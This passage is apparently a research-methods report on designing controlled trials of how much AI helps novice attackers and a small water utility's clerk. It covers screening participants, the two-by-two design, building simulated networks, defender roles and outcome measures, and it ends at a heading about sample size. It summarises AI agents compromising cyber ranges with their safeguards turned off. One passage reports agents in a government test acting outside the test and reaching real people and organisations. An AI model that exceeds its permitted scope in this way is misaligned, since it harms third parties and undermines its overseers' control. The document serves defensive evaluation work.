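Most hacking experiments recruit skilled people. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes one in which 61 of 269 candidates passed the screening. People with a well-known hacking certificate got further in the two-day experiment than people without it. Scores on a practical test correlated only moderately with progress (0.34), and adding the test to the certificate explained just 5.2 percent more of the variation. The test may predict progress better than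 this suggests if the researchers compared only people who had passed the screening, since those people were all fairly skilled.

Candidates for that experiment had a reason to exaggerate their skill, but a trial that pays novices gives skilled people a reason to fail the test deliberately. Researchers should therefore also check certificates, past jobs and courses, which are harder to hide than ability.

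Researchers could give attackers half an hour to try one easy and one hard practice challenge, and exclude anyone who solves the hard one. They could test clerks on routine computer tasks, such as adding a printer, resetting an account and installing an update. The clerks' test should leave out remote logins and weak passwords, because including them would coach the clerks on what the attackers will try.

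Researchers also need to ask participants about their experience with AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

### Why students make poor clerks

Another interviewee studied AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. Security researchers often use computing students for similar reasons. Students may be acceptable as attackers if they have had no security training, since a curious student with free time is one plausible kind of amateur.

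Students are much worse substitutes for the clerk. They are used to exploring unfamiliar software and face no consequences for breaking an imaginary utility, while an office manager may leave a setting alone for fear of stopping the pumps or the billing system. Students also don't have a real clerk's limits on time and authority.

Researchers can't simply adjust for the differences between students and clerks, because those differences may bias the measured uplift in opposite directions. Students know more to begin with, which leaves AI less to add, but they are probably also better at using AI. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving a dozen real clerks the same task. If the clerks do much worse or get stuck in different places, the student results are weak evidence about small operators.

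### What real clerks would cost

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of recruiting small operators' staff into a trial like this, but other studies allow a rough estimate. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* reports pay of $28 an hour for non-technical participants and $50 for those who did coding tasks. If 60 clerks each worked 20 hours at $50 an hour, and their employers received the same amount to pay for cover, the total would be $120,000. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, so paying clerks might be a fairly small part of the budget.

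Finding the clerks would be harder. Fewer than four in ten of the utilities that showed interest in the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot finished it. At that rate, researchers would need about 160 interested utilities to end up with 60 clerks. They would also need people to run the trial, and METR considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money. The biology trial took four people more than a year.

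A cheaper way to study real clerks is to use an existing programme. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages because they can't supply everyone at once. A state that gives AI tools to small utilities will probably have the same problem. If it chooses at random which utilities get the tools first, those still waiting form a control group. Researchers could then check which utilities had closed their exposed logins, though they could not measure an attacker's chance of success without a simulated attack.

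### The two-by-two design

Giving AI to neither side, to one side or to both makes four groups of contests, one for each probability in the net uplift formula. If the budget covers only three groups, the choice of which to drop determines what the trial can estimate:

| Group dropped | Can still estimate | Can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI, p(0,0) | Effect of giving either side AI when the other already has it | Net uplift, attacker uplift, defender uplift, interaction |
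| Only the attacker has AI, p(1,0) | Net uplift, defender uplift | Attacker uplift, interaction |
| Only the clerk has AI, p(0,1) | Net uplift, attacker uplift | Defender uplift, interaction |
| Both have AI, p(1,1) | Attacker uplift, defender uplift | Net uplift, interaction |

The group in which only the clerk has AI is the easiest to drop. Attackers can already get AI, so this situation is disappearing. The remaining groups still show how much the clerk's AI helps against an attacker who also has it (p(1,0) − p(1,1)). A state deciding whether to buy AI for its utilities needs that number more than the defender uplift against an unaided attacker.

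If researchers dropped the group in which both sides have AI, they would have to guess the interaction that the trial is meant to measure. They could instead keep all four groups and make one smaller. The estimate of the interaction would be imprecise, but it usually is, because testing an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a single effect.

### Who attacks whom

In the simplest arrangement, each clerk defends one network against one attacker. The contests are independent and easy to analyse, but each one requires a new clerk. Since clerks are hard to find, researchers may want each defended network to face several attackers.

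Those attackers should not share one live network, because one intruder's changes can help the next, as Sperisen and colleagues saw. A clerk who has caught one intruder will also be watching for more. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving each attacker a fresh copy of the network as the clerk left it.

With 40 clerks and four copies of each clerk's network, the trial would have 160 contests. Two copies of each network could go to attackers with AI and two to attackers without it, so that both kinds of attacker face identical defences. The contests would still reflect the work of only 40 clerks, so the analysis should not treat them as if they involved 160 independent defenders.

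A copied network also has nobody looking after it, so attacks on it can test whether the clerk's preparations keep intruders out, but not whether the clerk would notice an intruder and call the vendor. A sensible compromise is to copy each network first, then have the clerk defend the original against one live attacker.

The scenario also allows attackers to give up on one utility and try another. If only some utilities have AI, it may appear to prevent attacks that it only diverts to the others. The clerks at all the utilities offered to one attacker should therefore have the same access to AI. A separate test could offer attackers a mix of utilities with and without AI to measure how many attacks move elsewhere, which would matter to a state that can provide AI to only some of its utilities.

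### How design changed the answer in biology

Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to practice laboratory techniques for making a virus, using harmless materials. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the computer-based study, *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks*, novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

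| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 47 had a scientific or technical background |
| Task | Physical laboratory work | Written questions and coding |
| Success | Completing all three core tasks | Correct answers |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | From 1.5 hours a question to 13 hours for the longest task |
| AI | Models from three companies, safety filters off | Models from several companies, safeguards on |

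The task probably explains much of the gap. A chatbot can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a laboratory novice still has to do the work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants also had to complete all three tasks to count as successful, so partial progress did not count. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

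The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

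Time limits may have mattered too. People without AI could learn a lot from videos over 156 hours in the laboratory, but someone with 90 minutes to answer a specialist question has little chance to catch up using a search engine.

Neither study drew out the full capabilities of its models, a task researchers call elicitation, which depends on the user as well as the AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. In the computer-based study, novices using AI scored 25 percent on a molecular biology test, compared with 49 percent for AI working alone.

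On one task in the computer-based study, the group with AI went against the trend and scored lower than the control group, 53 percent to 58 percent. Researchers had given both groups the research paper that described the method the task required. The researchers suspect that the paper removed AI's advantage, though they had also left part of the question out of the instructions. Similarly, a trial that gives every clerk correct instructions could make a chatbot look useless.

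*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The same caution applies to comparing results from a quiz about pump controls with results from a trial in which a clerk has to change them.

### Choosing the AI condition

"With AI" can mean many things, and the two sides need not have the same set-up. These settings would suit the water utility:

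| Choice | Attacker | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Agent | Chatbot |
| Model | Strongest one the public can use, version fixed | One that a small office would probably use, version fixed |
| Safeguards | On, with a smaller group that has them off | On |
| Budget | $1,000 | An ordinary subscription |
| Extra practice with AI | Several hours | None |
| Resources without AI | Internet and ready-made tools | Internet and the vendor's phone line |

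Real attackers choose their hobby and can spend weeks learning to use an agent, while few clerks would have the time. A study can therefore reasonably give extra practice only to attackers, though this may look unfair. To learn what AI could do for better-prepared clerks, researchers can add a trained group, as long as they don't present its results as typical. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI now and how well they might do after a few more years of practice.

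Leaving safeguards on shows what an attacker can do with an ordinary commercial service, while turning them off better indicates what someone could do with an unrestricted open model. Evidence on how much safeguards matter is mixed. Aguirre and colleagues found that half of their participants with AI met refusals, while the computer-based biology study reports that 89.6 percent had little difficulty with safeguards. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts everyone whose written comments did not mention such difficulty. Researchers should also record the clerk's refusals, since a request to test the utility's own login can look like an attack.

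Control groups need internet access because people use the internet in real life. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, points out that search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers and all known AI services on the laptops and the network. The computer-based study relied on participants to choose a search page without AI answers, which takes less work to set up but is easier for participants to forget.

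Hong and colleagues also let people read online forums but not post questions. That rule keeps outside help from affecting the results, but in a cybersecurity trial it would exclude the human teachers that some novice attackers have. Such a trial could provide a volunteer who answers a fixed number of questions from attackers in either group.

### Running the agent alone

If an agent can carry out the whole attack, a trial of novices with agents may mainly measure the agent's ability. To check this, researchers can run the same agent alone on copies of the same networks, with the same budget and one short instruction that names the target and the goal. The novices' contribution is the success rate of novices using the agent minus the success rate of the agent alone.

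That contribution could be positive, as when a participant in Yu and colleagues' penetration-testing study told an agent to abandon an unproductive approach, but it was often negative in the computer-based biology study.

Researchers should write the agent's instruction before anyone tries it on the networks, so that they can't tailor it to a known solution. Someone may restart a frozen process, as in RAND's retest, but must not suggest what to try next. Researchers should also run the agent many times, because it may succeed once and fail the next time.

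If novices add almost nothing to the agents' attacks, later trials can use agents for most of the attacks and spend the money saved on clerks. Researchers can also keep the copied networks and test newer agents on them, which would update the attacker's side of the result within days. Measuring how a better chatbot affects defenders would still require new clerks.

### Ethics and publication

The simulated network must have no connection to real systems. In one experiment, IARPA (2025) told participants not to scan or access the parts of the network that the organisers used to run the experiment. Such rules are not enough when people use agents, as the off-limits actions in Yu and colleagues' study showed. The network should also block anything the rules forbid.

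Researchers should tell clerks, before they agree to take part, that someone will attack the simulated utility. This will make the clerks more alert than usual, but researchers can reduce the effect by spreading the trial over several weeks and not saying when the attack will come. Employers should not see individual results, because a clerk who lets an intruder in could suffer for it at work. An ethics board should approve the plan, as one did for the laboratory trial. Participants in that trial could also withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent.

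Teaching amateurs to break into a water utility is risky. Hong and colleagues reduced a similar risk by splitting the work into separate tasks with unrelated, harmless materials. A cybersecurity trial could use imaginary equipment with invented flaws and not explain the solution afterwards. Participants might still learn to direct an agent, a skill they could use elsewhere, so researchers should limit practice to what the trial needs.

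An advisory board that included national security experts approved publication of the laboratory trial. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum (an AI industry group), each had a representative on the board. They had no authority over the trial's design, but a board without funders would be better placed to approve results that a funder might dislike.

Secrecy also limits what others can learn from these studies. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed 16 studies, three of which they did not expect to publish for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said it was often impossible to tell from AI companies' reports whether participants had had a day or a week. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the participants' backgrounds, time limits, model versions, safeguards and results for every group, but share attack logs, prompts and copies of the networks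 only with vetted researchers.

### Common failures

| Failure | Sign | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Controls secretly use AI | Sudden improvement overnight, or text that looks pasted in | Provide locked-down laptops and let people admit it later without penalty |
| Controls give up | More unfinished work or departures among people without AI | Pay well and keep sessions short |
| People with AI barely use it | Very few messages in the logs | Offer practice before the draw, but keep these people in the main analysis |
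| Skilled people pose as novices | Controls finish difficult steps quickly | Check work history and certificates |
| Participants share tips | Controls from the same place make the same unusual mistake | Recruit from many places and separate the groups |
| The model changes during the trial | Refusals become more common after a certain date | Get the provider to keep one version available |
| The model is out of date before publication | A newer agent does much better on the same networks | Publish early results and rerun the agent-only test |

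It is hard to rule out secret use of AI by the control group. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people assigned to work without AI admitted using it for help with the study, and others may have used it without admitting it. Prizes for success make attackers try harder but also give the control group a reason to cheat, so researchers who offer them need stricter monitoring.

Controls may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) had this problem in a trial with software developers, who chose their own tasks and learned only afterwards whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the "no AI" condition. METR concluded that its estimate was unreliable and probably too low. Assigning fixed tasks would stop clerks from choosing only those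 they were willing to do without AI, but people who depend on AI might still refuse to join.

New models are likely to appear before any large trial ends. Four came out during the laboratory trial, and its participants got access to two of them partway through. This kept the trial closer to what people could use at the time, but the result reflects a mixture of models. For the clerk and the attacker, it would be better to fix the models at the start and use the agent-only test to see how much has changed by the end.

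## Building the test network and setting the defender's role

The trial also needs a network for the clerk to look after and the attacker to break into. The best-documented test networks imitate companies and usually have no defender. A small water utility has fewer machines than those companies but more problems left over from years of shortcuts, and these problems affect how much AI can help either side.

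### What to copy from a small operator

Old software matters because AI agents can now exploit publicly known flaws on request. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many systems with missing updates "very soon, if not now". The test network should have a realistic reason to run old software, such as a pump program that won't run on anything newer. The clerk then can't install an update, so a chatbot doesn't help by recommending one.

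Shared passwords matter just as much. Whenever AI attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* succeeded in moving from one machine to another, they used login details. Giving every imaginary employee a unique, strong password would close off that route. It would also make the clerk's job too easy, because changing a shared password at a real utility can lock out three colleagues and the equipment vendor.

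The outside IT provider can help the defender but also gives the attacker a possible way in, since providers often connect remotely. A researcher can play the provider on the phone, working from a script and taking as long to call back as real providers do.

The logs should have gaps. An office router might keep a week of records, and a pump controller might keep none. Researchers need a complete recording for their own analysis, but the clerk shouldn't be able to see it, because the clerk could then give the chatbot much better evidence than it would have at a real utility.

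A test network for a water utility also needs a simulated tank and pumps, so that a wrong setting has a visible effect. Ethan Ho built a similar simulation for a student project at Stanford, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. He tested four AI models on a simulated water-treatment control system and an online business application, and his benchmark took into account whether the models kept the systems available. A network for a clinic would instead need an appointment system and invented patient records.

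### Checking the copy against real operators

The number of weaknesses affects the result as much as their type. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding and using each weakness, independently of the others, and a chatbot helps the clerk fix two of them.

| Weaknesses at the start | Attack success before the fixes | Attack success after two fixes | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
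| 10 | 89% | 83% | 6 points |

The clerk did the same work in both cases. Researchers who plant too many flaws, perhaps to make sure attackers find something, could wrongly conclude that AI barely helps defenders.

No single data source covers every weakness. Internet scans can find remote logins and outdated software that outsiders can reach, but not what is inside the network. Surveys cover policies but rely on people's own answers. To learn about shared passwords and missing logs, researchers would probably have to visit utilities and promise them confidentiality.

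Researchers should then build perhaps 20 networks instead of one supposedly typical one. If half of real utilities lack a second login check, about ten of the 20 networks should lack one too. If all 20 have a login page open to the internet, the results apply only to utilities that have one.

Weaknesses also tend to occur together. If half of utilities have outdated software and half have no useful logs, the share with both would be a quarter were the two problems unrelated, but it could be as high as half. Separate survey percentages don't show how many utilities have both, which is another reason to visit some of them.

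As a final check, researchers could show an IT provider anonymous descriptions of ten networks, five real and five simulated, and ask which are simulated. If the provider can easily tell, the researchers should ask what gave them away.

### The British ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from three cyber ranges that are useful reference points. It built its earlier ranges by arranging machines, services and flaws into a chain that an attacker can follow, but Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, has no such planted route.

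| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it imitates | A small, weakly defended company network | A network with industrial controls | The hardened network of a company doing sensitive research |
| Planted route | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defence during the attack | None | None | Automatic protection software, but nobody responding |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview: none, later 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |

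AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average. The test did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network.

The same version of the model failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Researchers building a simulated water utility should therefore score the office network and the pump controls separately. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished both ranges. It also notes that attackers on these ranges start with access to the network, which the attacker in the water scenario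 has to gain first.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported the newest results on December 1. AISI had spent five months building the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

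Several conditions limit what these results show about real attacks. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. The network had no real users, cloud login services or old systems. AISI also had to disable one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

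The models also started from a better position than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let them make their connections look like they came from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the machines that face the internet. The results are strong evidence about what these models can do from inside a hardened network, but weaker evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

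A similar mistake would ruin the water trial. If attackers could bypass the exposed login page, a clerk who had correctly secured it would still lose, and AI advice that worked would look worthless. AISI made its mistake despite help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC, so a smaller research team should expect to make mistakes too.

### Why tests now need active defenders

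After RAND's retest, Sperisen and colleagues called for active defenders because researchers can't tell whether the next model is more dangerous if nearly every attacker with AI reaches the goal.

There is good evidence that adding defenders would make these tests informative again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, it scored only 52 percent, almost the same as the older model's 51. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on an open set of ranges and found that they left warning signs when they faced defences. In one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* scenario, an AI defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

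Sperisen and colleagues accept that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. They give no price, but the Zero Energy figures allow a rough comparison. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours. Keeping one person on duty throughout at $50 an hour would cost about $9,200, compared with about $2,000 for the AI model. A full security team would cost several times more.

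For the water utility, though, an attentive defender would be as unrealistic as no defender at all. Even organisations with security teams can miss intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised test attacks that gained extensive control at both organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. We can't estimate a detection rate for clerks from two organisations facing expert attackers, but researchers should be suspicious if most clerks in a trial catch the intruder.

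### What to borrow from competitions

Student contests already pit defenders against live attackers. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of eight protect a company network from professional attackers while keeping its websites and email running, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*. All teams start with the same set-up. They must also do business tasks, such as setting up a new service or documenting company policies.

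The water trial should borrow all three features: identical networks, points for keeping services running and ordinary work to do. The ordinary work is especially useful because it divides the clerk's attention. The trial should not recruit similar defenders, because students who have trained for such a competition are far more skilled than the clerk. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes how seven veterans spent two days at the 2026 national final attacking the network that ten student teams were defending.

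The format also works with AI on both sides. *swarnam at wrccdc regionals* (qweary, 2026) reports that a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same network as the students, with the same tasks, at a regional final in March 2026. The blog's author, one of the attackers, also used a group of AI agents. A year earlier, Anthropic had entered Claude in an eight-hour qualifier, where it placed 10th of 28 teams. Researchers could use this format to compare a clerk, a clerk with a chatbot and a defensive agent on identical networks.

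The 2025 contest between AI agents reported in *Cybersecurity AI* is a useful lesson in scoring. It had 23 matches between two teams, each with one agent attacking and another defending.

| What counts as success | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other team's machine | 13 |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 |
| Fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 |
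| Also kept the other team out | 7 |

Defenders look about twice as successful as attackers in the second row and slightly less successful in the third. Some defending agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw and disrupted the service. A clerk following a chatbot's advice could disrupt the pumps in the same way.

Each match lasted only 15 minutes, which may partly explain why 12 of the 23 ended in draws. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used 20-minute matches, which are still far too short for a clerk who needs to phone the vendor. In a few of the 15-minute matches, researchers couldn't tell whether the defence had worked or the attacker had failed. Hack The Box, which supplied the machines, does not publish a list of their flaws. Researchers running the water trial should keep such a list and also run each attack on an untouched copy of the network.

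### Four roles for the defender

| Role | What the clerk does | What researchers can measure | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | How well an attack works on an unattended network | Any benefit from the clerk's AI |
| Preparation only | Works on the network, then leaves before the attack | Whether the clerk's changes keep attackers out | Whether the clerk would notice an attack |
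| Live response | Works on the network while the attack may be under way | Whether the clerk notices and acts in time | Little, if the clerk's hours are realistic |
| Recovery afterwards | Takes over a network that an attacker has disrupted | How long it takes to restore service | Whether the clerk could have prevented the attack |

For a defender who may not look at a log for weeks, the main role should be preparation only. The clerk spends about four of the week's 168 hours on the computers. An attack that starts at a random moment has only about a 3 percent chance of overlapping with the clerk's afternoon if it lasts one hour, and about an 11 percent chance if it lasts 15 hours.

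A novice who explores the network for five days would have a 74 percent chance of overlapping with the clerk's weekly IT session. Live response therefore matters more against slow human attackers than against fast agents, and a small group of live contests is enough to test it. Even when the times overlap, the clerk may be busy with other work, such as fixing the printer. If the utility has a monitoring company, live response deserves a larger share of the budget because the company can respond on the other six days.

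Recovery is the best task to add to the defender's preparation. The clerk has an obvious reason to ask the chatbot for help once the pump screen has gone blank, but often has none before an attack. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, reports that a trade group is urging infrastructure executives to prepare for recovery. Recovery does not change the attacker's chance of success, so researchers should report it separately from net uplift.

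All clerks should recover the same disrupted network, whether or not an attacker broke into the one they were defending. Otherwise, the recovery test would include only clerks whose defences had failed, and those who failed with AI may be less capable than those who failed without it. When a clerk says the network is clean, researchers can run the attacking agent again. Because agents can build on an earlier break-in, the second attack could reveal changes the clerk missed.

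The trial still needs some attacks with no defender. They show whether the attack works at all and how much the clerk's preparation changed its chance of success.

### Fitting weeks into hours

Researchers can shorten a trial by skipping the time when nobody is working. The clerk could work five full afternoons over two real weeks, each representing one week at the utility. In live contests, the attacker works between the clerk's sessions for as long as the scenario allows, and the clock then jumps to the next afternoon. This takes 20 hours of the clerk's time, and nobody has to work faster than usual.

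The logs need routine entries for the skipped days. Without them, the attacker's activity might be almost the only thing recorded, and the clerk would find it too easily.

Shortening the work itself is riskier. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment can't replace long-term observation of a real security team. In the experiment, 80 software and IT workers each played 40 rounds against an automated attacker, choosing one part of a network in every round. This is even further from the clerk's job, because the players made a security decision every round, while the clerk may go weeks without making one.

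Clerks will also be unusually alert because they know that an attack is coming, even if they don't know when. To counter this, researchers can fill most of each afternoon with billing and other office work, and pay for that work too, so that clerks have a reason to do more than watch for intruders. Researchers can also add harmless oddities, such as a faulty water-level sensor or a colleague who keeps mistyping a password.

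These measures probably won't remove the problem, so researchers should measure it. They can count how often clerks open the logs in quiet weeks and compare this with how often real clerks do. They can then estimate the chance of noticing an intruder as

chance of noticing = chance of looking × chance of recognising the intruder after looking

Suppose clerks in the trial check the logs in 90 percent of weeks, and AI raises their chance of recognising an intruder in the logs from 40 to 60 percent. Their chance of noticing the intruder in a given week then rises from 36 to 54 percent, a gain of 18 points. If clerks outside the trial check the logs only one week in four, their chance rises from 10 to 15 percent, a gain of 5 points. Even 5 points may be too high, because someone who rarely reads logs is probably worse at interpreting them.

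No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a compressed schedule raises alertness. Researchers could estimate it roughly by having a dozen clerks do the same work over five real weeks and comparing how often they check the logs with the rate under the compressed schedule.

### A specification for the water utility

The details below are assumptions for one version of the network, to be adjusted after visits to real utilities.

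| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Office | Six computers, including one that can't take updates because the pump software needs an old system |
| Pump controls | Two simulated pumps and a tank, which someone can also run by hand |
| Remote access | One login page open to the internet, with no second login check, which the vendor also uses |
| Password | Weak but not the factory default, and shared by the staff and the vendor |
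| Logs | Seven days on the office router and none on the pump controls, plus a hidden full recording for researchers |
| Backups | Office files in the cloud, but pump settings only with the vendor |
| Outside help | A researcher playing the vendor, who calls back the next working day in the scenario |
| Clerk | Five four-hour afternoons, with about an hour of each available for security |
| Attacker | Five days, several similar utilities to choose from and no access at the start |
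| Attacker's goal | The clerk can no longer monitor the pumps remotely |

The vendor also uses the exposed login, so the clerk can't switch it off without losing the vendor's help. A good fix would keep the vendor's access but keep strangers out. A chatbot could help the clerk find such a fix, or it could give confident advice that leaves the utility without support.

The network must also be isolated from the real internet. In July 2026, AISI ran seven AI models with internet access on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, investigators found 19 cases of agents acting outside the test. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that real people and organisations were among the targets. An attacking agent in the water trial should be able to reach only the test network and the service that runs its model. People can use a separate laptop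 to search the web.

Before the first clerk arrives, researchers should make four checks:

1. **Attack the untouched network.** Run the agent alone several times. If it never reaches the goal, the network is probably too hard to show any benefit from the clerk's work.
2. **Fix every listed weakness and attack again.** If the agent still gets in, read the recording to find out how. The cause may be a building mistake, as with Zero Energy's router, or a real flaw that nobody knew about. Correct a building mistake, but add a real flaw to the list.
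3. **Try the correct fix.** Someone who didn't build the network should be able to finish it in the time allowed, including the wait for the vendor, with the pumps still running.
4. **Watch a real clerk for one afternoon.** If the clerk spends most of it looking for intruders, add more office work.

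## Choosing outcomes, sample size and analysis

Once the test network passes these checks, researchers must decide what to count as a result and how many contests between an attacker and a clerk to run. A trial of realistic size can measure how much AI helps the attacker. Measuring net uplift takes several times as many contests, and few research groups could run enough to estimate precisely how much the clerk's AI changes the attacker's gain from AI (the interaction).

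### What to measure

| Outcome | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full compromise | Whether the attacker reached the goal in the time allowed | Gives no credit for a near miss |
| Steps completed | How far along the attack chain the attacker got | Four steps out of five may do no harm |
| Time to compromise | How long anyone had to react | Many attackers never finish |
| Time to detection | How long the intruder went unnoticed | Doesn't exist if nobody got in |
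| Service hours lost | How long the utility ran without remote monitoring | A few long outages can dominate the average |
| Successful recovery | Whether the clerk restored service and removed the intruder | Depends on backups and the vendor as well as on AI |

The net uplift formula uses full compromise, which in the water scenario means the clerk loses remote monitoring of the pumps within five days.

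Counting completed steps is most useful when few attackers finish. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on industrial controls. No model finished the longer attack, so counting only full compromises on it would have given all seven the same score.

The steps need to start early in the chain. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues registered a partial milestone for each task, but these came so late that they barely separated people who had made a good start from people who had made none. Their more detailed count of 22 steps came from an exploratory analysis. A water trial could register five steps in advance: finding the login page, getting past it, reaching the office network, reaching the pump controls and cutting off monitoring.

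Time to detection can mislead even when researchers record it perfectly. If a chatbot helps a utility's clerk keep out clumsy intruders, the ones who still get in are harder to spot, so the average time to detection rises even though the utility is safer. Researchers can avoid this by recording the hours an intruder spent inside unnoticed, and entering zero when nobody got in.

### Why recovery can matter more than the break-in

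A large company can often keep working while its security team deals with an intruder. A small utility may have only one person who knows how to run the pumps by hand, and its vendor may have the only copy of the pump settings. A two-hour outage and a three-day outage both count as one full compromise, though they affect the utility's customers very differently.

Some invented numbers show how far the two measures can diverge:

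| | Attack success | Average outage | Hours lost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk without AI | 30% | 60 hours | 18 |
| Chatbot helps only with recovery | 30% | 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Chatbot helps only with prevention | 20% | 60 hours | 12 |

The chatbot in the second row does not reduce attack success, but it saves more hours of outage than the one in the third row. Researchers can estimate the average outage from the separate recovery test, in which every clerk repairs the same disrupted network. This assumes that the test outage resembles those that real attackers cause.

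The main outcome should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer that wants to know whether its model makes amateurs more dangerous needs to measure attack success. A state considering buying AI for its utilities should probably care more about hours lost.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering a single primary outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice before the experiment begins. Researchers who choose among six outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion they hoped for. The registered plan for the water trial should state the goal, the five-day limit, which groups the researchers will compare and whether they will report differences or ratios.

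Plans sometimes have to change. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold. They reported the change, and because they made it before they knew who had been using AI, it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

### A worked example

Suppose a trial produces these rates of full compromise:

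| | Clerk without AI | Clerk with AI | Effect of the clerk's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Attacker with AI | 45% | 30% | −15 points |
| Effect of the attacker's AI | +25 points | +18 points | Interaction: −7 points |

Attacker uplift is 25 points against a clerk without AI. The attacker's AI adds only 18 points against a clerk with AI, so the interaction is 18 − 25 = −7. Net uplift is 30 − 20 = 10 points, which matches the formula: 25 − 8 − 7 = 10.

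The clerk's chatbot is nearly twice as useful against attackers who have AI as against those who don't. It cuts the success rate of AI-assisted attacks by a third, from 45 to 30 percent, but the utility is still worse off than before either side had AI, when 20 percent of attacks succeeded. A company selling the chatbot could truthfully advertise the one-third reduction, even though a critic could truthfully reply that AI has raised successful attacks by half.

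The interaction also depends on which measure researchers use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. By that measure, AI multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 2.25 against an unaided clerk and by 2.5 against an aided one, so the clerk's AI seems to make the attacker's AI more valuable. The corresponding odds ratios, which many statistical programs report by default, are 3.3 and 3.1, and the interaction almost disappears.

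All of these calculations are correct, but differences are the better choice here because they convert directly into numbers of utilities. If 100 similar utilities each face one attack, a net uplift of 10 percentage points means ten more of them lose their monitoring.

Readers should also check how a study defines its interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. Yates halved the difference, so he would have reported this interaction as −3.5 points.

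### How many contests?

The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of contests needed in each group:

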